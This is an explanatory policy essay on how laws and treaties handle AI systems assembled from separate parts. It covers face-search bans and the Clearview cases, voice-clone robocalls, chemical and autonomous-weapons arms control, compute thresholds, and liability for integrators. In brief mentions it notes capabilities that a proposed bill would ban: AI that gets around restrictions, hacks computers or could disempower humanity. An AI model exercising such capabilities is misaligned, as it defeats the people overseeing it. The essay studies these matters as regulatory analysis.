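Since 2 February 2025, the Act has also prohibited AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of pictures from the internet or security cameras. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Targeting this data source is sensible because the face index was the hardest part of I-XRAY to replace.

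The ban has no exception for police work, so police in the EU may not build an index like Clearview AI's, which American police use to identify abused children. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army could still build an index to identify dead enemy soldiers. Ukraine has used Clearview's index for this purpose.

The ban also does not cover some dangerous indexes. Governments can still build databases from passport photographs, and a stalker who collects the faces of students at one college could argue that the scraping was targeted. The ban applies to people who create or expand a database, but not to those who only search an existing one.

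The European fines against Clearview rest on older data protection law. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to €95.7 million. Clearview has no office in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, arguing that Clearview had ignored the earlier decisions. A criminal case could at least make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe.

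Meanwhile, Clearview's index grew from about 3 billion pictures in 2020 to more than 60 billion by 2025. European regulators have had more success against customers within their jurisdiction. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview, and the company does not currently sell its service in the EU.

Britain has spent four years trying to establish whether its law applies to Clearview. In 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data regulator, fined the company £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal reversed that decision in 2025. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* describes the next appeal. British law applies to foreign companies that monitor people's behaviour in Britain.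 Clearview argues that it only supplies pictures and that its customers do any monitoring. The ICO replies that collecting and organising the pictures is itself monitoring.

Clearview's lawyers said all 236 of its clients were police, military, law enforcement or national security bodies. The campaign group Privacy International argues that working for foreign police does not exempt the company (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026.

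Any maker of a component could use Clearview's argument. If each company is responsible only for its own step, nobody is responsible for the combination. The higher tribunal's reading suits combined systems better because, under it, a supplier is responsible for an index built to identify people, even if somebody else runs the search.

Clearview also told the court that the deletion order would put it out of business, which suggests that deletion is a far stronger penalty than the fine. However, a regulator would need access to Clearview's computers to confirm the deletion.

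American courts have had more influence because Clearview is an American company. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit that the ACLU, a civil liberties group, had brought under an Illinois law on biometric data. Clearview agreed to stop giving most private businesses nationwide access to its database. It stressed that it could still serve police and sell businesses its face-matching algorithm without the database. The settlement therefore restricted the data but not the software. This was reasonable, since a shop can use the algorithm to recognise staff who have agreed to it, but would need a large database to identify every passer-by.

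Money has been harder to obtain. In a separate class action, Clearview offered the people in its index a share of the company's future value instead of cash. A federal appeals court threw out that settlement in July 2026 and sent the case back. *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* (Wood, 2026) reports that the judges called the benefits "meager" and said a representative of the nationwide class should have agreed to them. *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that they also thought the deal was designed largely to give the lawyers a chance at a big future payment.

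Facebook's owner, Meta, had far more to lose. It paid $650 million to settle a similar Illinois case and, according to Anadolu Agency's *Major fines, lawsuits against Big Tech over AI and data practices*, agreed in 2024 to pay Texas a further $1.4 billion. It also deleted its face templates. Similar laws affected a rich company with many other products much more than a small one whose only important asset was the index.

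### Uses and purposes

A ban on a use can cover combinations of technologies that did not exist when lawmakers wrote it. In 1991 Congress prohibited most phone calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the consent of the person called. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with a voice-cloning program. The following month the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone companies, confirmed that the 1991 law covers cloned voices.

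The law doesn't stop a human impressionist from making the same call, or anyone from posting the recording online. But it may cover people who have lost their voices and make calls with a synthetic one. The FCC later proposed an exemption for them.

Enforcement has had mixed results. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a related law against faking caller ID numbers, and the phone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. Kramer said he would not pay, and a jury acquitted him of state criminal charges in 2025. Americans still receive about 50 billion automated calls a year, though many are legal. As with Clearview, regulators got money more easily from an established company than from a defendant who refused to cooperate.

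The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemicals according to their intended purpose. It counts any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, farming or industry, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. For example, a hospital can keep a small amount of a poison for research, but it couldn't justify keeping a tonne.

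The convention therefore doesn't need to list every chemical. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that wasn't on any of the convention's lists, but the attack was still a breach. States added the Novichok family to the lists the following year. The same rule covers the molecules that the drug-discovery program proposed in an afternoon, which a ban on named chemicals would have had to list one by one.

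The convention's lists of chemicals determine what inspectors check, not what is forbidden. States must declare factories that handle certain chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors visit those factories. Chlorine is on none of the lists because water companies and manufacturers use so much of it, but using it as a weapon is still illegal.

The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits very little legitimate work, because it allows chemists to use chemicals for lawful purposes. Its weakness is that a government can lie about its purpose. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Still, 193 states belong to the convention, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all 72,000 tonnes of their declared chemical weapons.

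Lawmakers could combine a broad ban and a narrow list in the same way for AI. They could prohibit identifying strangers in order to harm them, whatever tools someone uses, and require only the operators of very large face indexes to register and accept inspections. The number of searches would be useful evidence here too, because someone checking a new landlord makes one search, not 10,000. But a stalker also needs only one search, so this approach would work better against mass identification than against stalking.

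### A ban on capabilities

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would prohibit capabilities regardless of which parts produce them. In principle, this avoids listing every prohibited combination.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described the main prohibition in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release of 23 September, republished by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Today's best models might already meet the first definition, because they equal skilled people at many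 kinds of mental work. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

The phrase about easy modification matters for combined systems because it would cover a model that needs only a better scaffold. The phrase would also make it hard for developers to know whether they were breaking the law. For example, a developer who had tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 only in the standard scaffold could have honestly reported a score much lower than the model can reach.

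The bill also lists six "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

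Del Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw the systems that leading companies develop today. The sponsors' press release says current AI models can already do both things. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Schlangen also points out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

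Schlangen's reading of those words is hard to dispute. The words could even cover much weaker software, because developers have long used simple programs to tune a model's settings automatically, which is part of AI research. The sponsors might reply that they do want to restrict today's strongest models. According to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and some employees of AI companies support it. The sponsors' summary says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so they may expect companies to alter some existing models instead of destroying them. If so, the bill needs to specify how long a company can legally keep a model while changing it.

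The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers precursors, but these are the ingredients of toxic chemicals, and the treaty permits them for peaceful purposes. The bill would forbid a trait even if a developer wanted it for medical research. Lawmakers could narrow the ban with a severity threshold, for example by specifying how much a system must speed up AI research before the ban applies and how evaluators should measure the speedup.

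Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to test for the forbidden capacity in the model alone or in the whole system. A model might greatly accelerate AI research at a company with thousands of chips and an automated testing system, but do little on a student's laptop. Testing only the model could miss what the company's equipment adds. But if the law applied to the whole system, the student could legally own the same file that put the company in breach. And if general intelligence came from several agents with different owners, the forbidden system might have no single owner.

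Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill is still in committee, so it has no enforcement record. Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose permission to operate.

### Why some technologies are harder to control by treaty

A national law cannot bind another country's army, so governments that want to limit each other's weapons have to negotiate. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why negotiation works for some technologies and not others, given that almost all technology has both military and civilian uses. They argue that success depends partly on two things.

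Whether a ban on a military technology can be enforced depends partly on two things. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. A warship looks very different from a cargo ship, but many military drones look like civilian ones. The harder it is to tell them apart, the more closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armies and businesses use the technology. If they use it everywhere, inspectors who come to check one weapon may learn secrets about many others. Governments therefore need inspections that can expose cheating without revealing enough to help an enemy.

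| | Used for a few tasks | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | few barriers: long-range missiles | inspections reveal secrets: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | cheating is hard to detect: nuclear technology | both problems: drones, cyber weapons, space technology |

A simple calculation illustrates why having both problems is so much worse. Suppose inspectors need *d* days on site each year to be confident that nobody is cheating, each day costs the host country *s* units of secrecy, and no country will give up more than 20 units. A deal is possible only if

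d × s ≤ 20.

Let *d* be 2 when the uses are easy to tell apart and 10 when they are not, and let *s* be 1 for a technology with few uses and 5 for one used everywhere. Multiplying *d* by *s* gives a difficulty score of 2 for missiles, 10 for both warships and nuclear technology, and 50 for drones. Deals are possible for the first three but not for drones. The numbers are invented, but they show how two manageable problems can together prevent an agreement.

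Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies. They found that states had failed to reach arms control agreements on almost every technology with both problems, and had done better with the other groups. This evidence is useful but not decisive, because they judged how distinguishable and how widespread each technology was while already knowing which treaties had succeeded. They acknowledge that politics also affects the outcome.

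States sometimes agree to a ban they can't check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, even though many dangerous microbes also have peaceful uses. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which fits the theory's account of verification.

### Software added to a drone

Suppose an army has thousands of drones with cameras, each flown by a pilot who decides what to attack. An engineer installs a program that recognises vehicles and steers a drone towards them. The drone can now choose and attack a target after its radio link fails.

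An inspector could not tell by looking at the drone whether the software was installed. Finding the software on a computer also proves little, because civilian drones use similar software to follow and film cyclists. Vaynman and Volpe also consider how quickly someone can convert a civilian product to military use, because a slow conversion gives other countries time to notice. Installing a program can take minutes, and an army could reinstall it after the inspectors left.

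Inspectors would need to read the program's code or test it to learn what it does. They might then discover which targets it recognises and how to fool it, and an enemy that learned this could paint its vehicles differently. This kind of upgrade therefore has both problems the theory identifies.

News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in a particular strike, so observers can't easily settle the question after an attack either. Even a rule that a person must approve every attack may achieve little, because operators might come to approve a computer's recommendations automatically. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) describes this risk and mentions Lavender and The Gospel, which Israel's army reportedly used to help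 identify targets in Gaza. It adds that such systems are not necessarily autonomous weapons, because they support a decision instead of carrying out the attack.

As a partial remedy, an army could give an international body a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program but doesn't reveal what the program contains. If investigators later recovered a drone, they could check whether its software matched. Someone trusted would still have to examine the original program, and a state could cheat by using unregistered drones.

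AI companies may sometimes notice weapons development that inspectors cannot. Anthropic found the Russian team building a drone swarm because the team had used Claude to write the software. An army that used its own model would leave no record with an outside company.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one government can block a proposal. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements that a future instrument could contain, but not on whether it should be legally binding.

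The members met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November and agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The chair, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said the result could be binding, non-binding or a mixture (Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*).

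More than 100 states wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia repeatedly delayed the talks and that the United States did not support binding rules. Ukraine, which uses drones heavily in its war with Russia, was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a protocol.

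Campaigners had warned about the consensus rule before the meeting. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) attributes years of stalemate largely to states that used the rule to block progress. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the two-year plan a significant achievement but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

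The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but it still helped reduce the use and trade of mines in much of the world. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began withdrawing because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty without the main military powers can change what many countries do, but some members may leave when they think they need the weapon.

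### Limits that held

Governments have successfully restricted blinding lasers, which share features with combined systems, and this weakens the claim that combined systems are hard to ban. States adopted a protocol against the lasers in 1995, and it came into force in 1998. China had already offered one for sale and the US Army had been developing another, but no army has openly fielded one since.

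Vaynman and Volpe's two measures would suggest that this ban was unlikely to work. Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, businesses use them widely, and a blinding laser can look much like a range finder. The protocol also doesn't provide for inspections.

The ban on blinding lasers probably held because armies had little reason to cheat. They had other ways to stop enemy soldiers, and permanently blinding people seemed especially cruel. The ban also covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep their other lasers, including those that might blind someone by accident. If an army did use the banned kind, doctors would soon be treating large numbers of soldiers with the same unusual eye injuries.

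The most important difference with autonomous drones is that armies want them badly. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, but software can finish the attack without the pilot. The damage also looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. A narrow ban is still possible. If states prohibited only autonomous weapons that target people, as the Red Cross and others propose, they could keep systems that shoot down missiles, so they would give up less than under a full ban.

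Banknote forgery is a closer parallel to systems built from ordinary AI tools, because anyone can buy the scanner, image editor and colour printer needed to copy a note, and all three have innocent uses. Governments prohibit forging money but allow people to own printers. Central banks also print a pattern of small rings on many notes and have persuaded the makers of some copiers and image programs to include software that recognises banknotes and blocks attempts to copy them.

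A forger can get around this with an older scanner or free software, much as someone can avoid a company's safeguards by using an open-weight model. But the paper and some of the inks are hard to imitate, and banks check the notes they receive. In 2006, when scanners and colour printers were already common, the US Treasury estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 dollar notes was counterfeit.

Face search has some of the same advantages. It has few large operators, and they can check each uploaded photograph against a list of people who have opted out, as a copier checks for the rings. However, it has no later check like the bank's. A shopkeeper can refuse a forged note, but no one can take back a name and address once a stalker has learned them.

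## Dividing duties among model makers, integrators and users

Most combinations of AI tools will stay legal, so lawmakers also have to decide who must make them reasonably safe. They can put the duty on the company that trains the model, the integrator, the suppliers of the other parts, or the person who uses the result. California and New York have put nearly all of that duty on the largest model makers. The European Union regulates them too, but has other rules for finished systems and for products that injure people.

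### Why lawmakers started with models

Thousands of products may use the same model, but very few companies can train one of the most advanced ones. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice was drafted on the assumption that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. That is few enough for a regulator to get to know each one. These companies can also fix a fault in a model they host for every product that uses it, whereas integrators usually can't see inside the model.

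Lawmakers also had to specify which models they meant, and most chose training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used in training. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this choice in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds*. More compute tends to make a model more capable and therefore potentially more dangerous. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test, and a company that rents out the chips can confirm it. Developers can't easily evade the rule by using less compute, because the resulting model will generally be weaker. The rule also spares small firms, since compute is expensive.

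An Nvidia A100, a chip designed for AI work, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed, according to Heim and Koessler's figures. At that rate, it would need about a thousand years to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for the most advanced models.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. Large models can be harmless and small ones dangerous, and better methods let developers get more capability from less compute. They therefore want regulators to use compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, not for deciding which safeguards each one needs. The threshold also needs regular review. When they wrote, training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and the code's drafters warned that the EU's threshold might soon be out of date.

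### What the EU asks of model makers

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into pictures or video. The maker must document the model for regulators and integrators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its maker must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks.

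According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, these duties began on 2 August 2025, but makers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some of the procedure was still in draft in October. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year time limit for fines, with a maximum of ten years.

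Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the same legal duties, and the Commission may ask it for more information.

The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) covers models with systemic risk and "not AI systems". But signatories also agree to consider the software that other people may build the model into, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that makers must examine a model's "affordances" as well as its capabilities. Affordances are what the model's surroundings allow it to do, including the tools it can use.

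The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's standard for tests. Makers must use the best available methods to bring out a model's abilities, and must match the tests to the model's expected use and to the abilities of people who might misuse it. The examples include scaffolds and tools. A developer that tested GPT-6 Astra only in the weaker of its two scaffolds would probably fall short of this standard. The EU's rules for models therefore take tools into account, though a maker has to foresee a combination to test it.

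Evidence from actual use could reveal some of the combinations that makers fail to foresee. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, told the code's signatories in July 2026 that their monitoring after release can include an analysis of how people actually use a model. Such analysis would work best for models that the maker hosts.

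The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's rules on who is responsible for managing systemic risk. The model's maker must assign four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) within its own organisation, and outside integrators have no part in these arrangements.

The EU asks even less of makers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence, unless it poses a systemic risk. They don't have to write the usual documentation for regulators and integrators. They keep this exemption even if they sell tools and plug-ins that extend the model, as long as the model itself remains free and open. Makers' duties are therefore lightest for some of the models that outsiders can most easily combine with other technology.

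### The California and New York laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. All developers of covered models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a violation.

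Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeated violation could cost them up to $3 million.

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This exclusion is fair to model makers, but after a disaster people could argue for years about whether the model materially contributed, as they could about the hijacked AI tool in the Binance theft.

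### How far integrators are from the thresholds

Suppose a company takes a model trained with 10²⁵ operations and trains it a little further so that it can use some new tools. If this costs 0.1% as much compute as the original training, which is about what Toolformer's developers spent, then

- the company's own training takes 0.001 × 10²⁵ = 10²² operations;
- one third of the original training is 10²⁵ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations;
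- the second figure is about 333 times the first.

The second figure matters because, under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model takes on a maker's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission gives the same rule and says it expects modifiers to meet it only in exceptional circumstances. A single A100 could do the company's extra training in about a year, but would need about 340 years to reach the threshold. The company's training would fall short of the threshold in California's law by a factor of 10,000.

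Lowering the threshold would help only with integrators who train something. A person who connects an existing model to a face search engine does no training, so even a threshold of 1% would not apply. Yet an integrator can greatly improve a model's results by making such a connection.

The one-third rule also has some odd results. If a company knows that the original training took 10²⁶ operations, it can use up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ on changes before it reaches the threshold. That is more than three times the amount at which the law presumes a new model poses a systemic risk. But if the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it must use a threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ for a model with systemic risk, which is ten times lower.

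The Commission reasonably argues for a proportion because the same extra training takes more compute on a larger model, which means a fixed limit would treat makers of small and large changes unfairly. It chose one third partly because it thinks the original maker can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This suggests it expects the maker to foresee the effects of smaller changes.

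The gap is therefore smaller than the factor of 333 suggests, because the maker has a duty to think about cheap additions. But the maker has to guess what people will add, while the integrator, who knows, has no corresponding duty under the model rules. A maker can easily guess that someone will add a web browser, but not a private database it has never heard of.

The guidelines are also not binding. The Commission could decide that a modification that used little compute had changed a model enough to make the modifier responsible, and a court would have the final say. That would still not cover someone who only connected an unchanged model to something else.

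### The case for regulating uses

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that lawmakers should usually regulate what people do with AI instead of the models. The same model can write a children's story, draft a contract or assess a loan application. These uses can cause different harms, which different experts understand. Wang and colleagues call rules for the model "broad in scope, but shallow in substance" because they can address only what all the uses have in common, which is usually something technical such as the model's size.

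They warn that a compute threshold will miss harmful systems that need little compute, such as bots that spread misinformation, and may cover harmless ones, such as climate models. The second objection applies less to the EU's rules. The Commission's guidelines explicitly exclude a model trained only on weather patterns, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, because it isn't general-purpose.

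Companies may also adapt to a rule in ways that defeat its purpose. Wang and colleagues cite the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted a particular way of altering DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which may be at least as risky. A low compute threshold might similarly encourage AI developers to add tools instead of training larger models, though many already do this because it is cheaper.

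Wang and colleagues would still allow rules based on technical features if a rule on uses is impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. They accept that AI-assisted biological weapons might qualify, since penalties after a disaster could come too late. Heim and Koessler are also mainly concerned with large-scale harm, so the two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. They disagree mainly about how much the first filter should matter for everything else.

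### Late penalties and anonymous integrators

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell explained when it is better to regulate an activity in advance than to let victims sue afterwards. Lawsuits work poorly if the people responsible can't pay for the harm or are unlikely to face a claim. Both problems apply to an anonymous integrator. If the fine for an offence is €10,000 but the authorities catch only one offender in a hundred, the average penalty per offender is €100. A student who caused €1 billion of damage could never pay for it. A large model maker has a known address and far more money, so a rule it must follow before release can prevent harms that no later penalty would deter.

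That argument is strong when the integrator couldn't easily get the model's capability elsewhere. It is weak for I-XRAY, where a patient person could have done the language model's work. A rule for the model's maker would also not have affected the face search engine.

To choose a better target, Wang and colleagues suggest that regulators trace the whole "risk chain", the steps that lead from someone's intention to the harm, and find what makes each step difficult. Someone making a biological weapon, for example, needs knowledge, materials and a laboratory. AI may make the knowledge easier to get, but the person still has to deal with suppliers, who can check their customers. Regulators should then ask whether existing safeguards depend on a difficulty that AI has reduced. A rule that relied on keeping methods secret might stop working, while one that restricted materials could still be effective.

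This resembles the earlier method of listing a system's components and finding the one hardest to replace. It also avoids a choice between models and uses, because the best target may be a supplier of something else.

### Resilience and stronger institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that don't rely only on aligning models or keeping them from people who would misuse them. They call resilience the most neglected defence, and have started a research organisation, STABL, partly to study it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, recommended resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

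Resilience means being able to limit the damage from an attack or accident and recover from it. It is especially useful against combinations that nobody has foreseen, because a defender doesn't need to know which parts an attacker will use. A company that installs security fixes within hours is better protected against attacks by people, ordinary programs and AI agents.

Since August 2026, California has required registered data brokers to process deletion requests that residents submit through a single state website. Submitting one request is much less work than opting out of each people-search service separately, but the law still lets brokers keep a lot of information from public records, which can include addresses.

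Kapoor and colleagues also want institutions to change as AI improves. For example, AI may help scientists find new drugs, but patients won't benefit quickly if trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could make testing faster and more efficient. Slow regulation is also a problem for combined systems. A regulator that takes four years to settle whether its law covers Clearview AI can't respond quickly to one that two students built in four days.

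There are two main objections to relying on resilience. It often makes potential victims and public bodies pay for protection against products that other people profit from. It also does little about irreversible harm, such as a stalker learning someone's address. Kapoor and colleagues accept that society needs several kinds of defence, including aligned models.

### Duties for integrators and suppliers

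The EU AI Act already has rules for some combined systems. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, the Commission would treat several AI systems that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that this would also apply to connected agents, and that a company couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. This answers much of the complaint that regulation covers only single models.

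However, whether a system falls into the Act's high-risk category depends on what its provider intends it to do. A system that someone could use for a listed high-risk purpose is not in the category if its provider intended something else. If another person later changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one, that person can become the provider and take on the duties.

The Act also requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access the provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

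The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the EU has postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. The EU did this partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and by October the standards bodies had published only one of them.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply much sooner, to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology is so complicated that proving a defect is impractical, a court can sometimes presume one.

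Several parts of the directive suit combined systems well. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to connect to it. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, unless the defect came from the finished product's design. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market can count as its manufacturer. Whether a modification is substantial depends on how it affects the product and its risks, so an integrator can be responsible without doing any model training.

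American courts have a similar rule for component suppliers. Wang and colleagues explain that a supplier is liable only if the component is defective, if joining it to the product makes it defective, or if the supplier plays a substantial role in joining them. They argue that this rule will be hard to apply to AI because an integrator who fine-tunes a model changes the component itself, and a court may not be able to separate the original from the changes.

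Telling components apart is a problem for fine-tuning but not for most tools. Investigators could easily distinguish I-XRAY's camera, search engine and language model. But all three worked correctly, so a victim might have no defective part to blame.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop outside a business. Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for a loss of privacy alone.

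### Who would be responsible for glasses that name strangers

Suppose a company sells glasses in the EU that show the wearer strangers' names and addresses. Two students then build a similar pair from parts and use it privately.

| Rules | The company's glasses | The students' glasses |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for models, since August 2025 | the language model's maker must document the model, and test its risks if it is one of the most advanced | the same for the model's maker, nothing for the students |
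| California's law, since January 2026, and New York's, from January 2027 | the largest model developers must have general safety plans and report critical incidents | the same for developers, nothing for the students |
| EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | the company must manage risks, keep records and have the system assessed before selling it | probably nothing |
| EU data protection law, since 2018 | the company usually needs strangers' explicit consent to identify their faces | possibly the same in public places |
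| EU product liability, from 9 December 2026 | the company must pay for certain injuries if a defect caused them | nothing, because they sell nothing |

The duties for models would have little effect on either pair. The face-matching part does only one narrow job, so it isn't a general-purpose model and its maker has no duties under those rules. The rules do apply to the language model, which a person could replace. The code of practice requires makers of the most advanced models to look for risks to fundamental rights. But the four risks they must always assess are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, which don't include naming strangers. Naming strangers also falls far below California's threshold for a catastrophe.

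The rules for high-risk systems fit the company's glasses much better. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance) as a high-risk use. But according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the rules will apply to a system already in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that, so the company could avoid them for some time by starting early. A company that sold ordinary camera glasses and prohibited face recognition might avoid the rules altogether, leaving the duties to whoever made an app that added face recognition.

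Private wearers have no duties as users under the Act, because it exempts purely personal activity. Data protection law has a similar exemption, but it may not protect someone who scans faces in the street. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that the exemption didn't cover a man whose home security camera also filmed a public footpath. Even where the law applies, a regulator would have to find the wearer to enforce it. In most of the United States, the students would not need a stranger's consent to scan their face, though misusing the information could break other laws, such as those against stalking.

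Suppose a stalker uses the company's glasses to find a woman's home and injures her. She could sue the company under the new directive, arguing that the glasses were defective because they had no safeguard against this. The company might reply that they worked as designed. A court would have to decide how safe the public is entitled to expect such glasses to be. Even a company that sold only camera glasses could hardly claim that nobody foresaw a connection to face search, since the students demonstrated one in 2024.

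If the stalker frightened her but did not injure her, she would need evidence of medically recognised psychological harm to claim under the directive. She might have a better claim against whoever unlawfully processed her facial data, because data protection law allows compensation for distress.

Nobody has to test the students' glasses before the students use them. The makers of the camera, search engine and language model do not have to check whether anyone has combined their products, and the students do not have to tell them. Applying the high-risk rules to every hobbyist would be intrusive and almost impossible to enforce.

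It would be more practical to make the face search engine check its customers, limit their searches and offer an easy opt-out. This would protect people from both pairs of glasses, as long as both used that engine.
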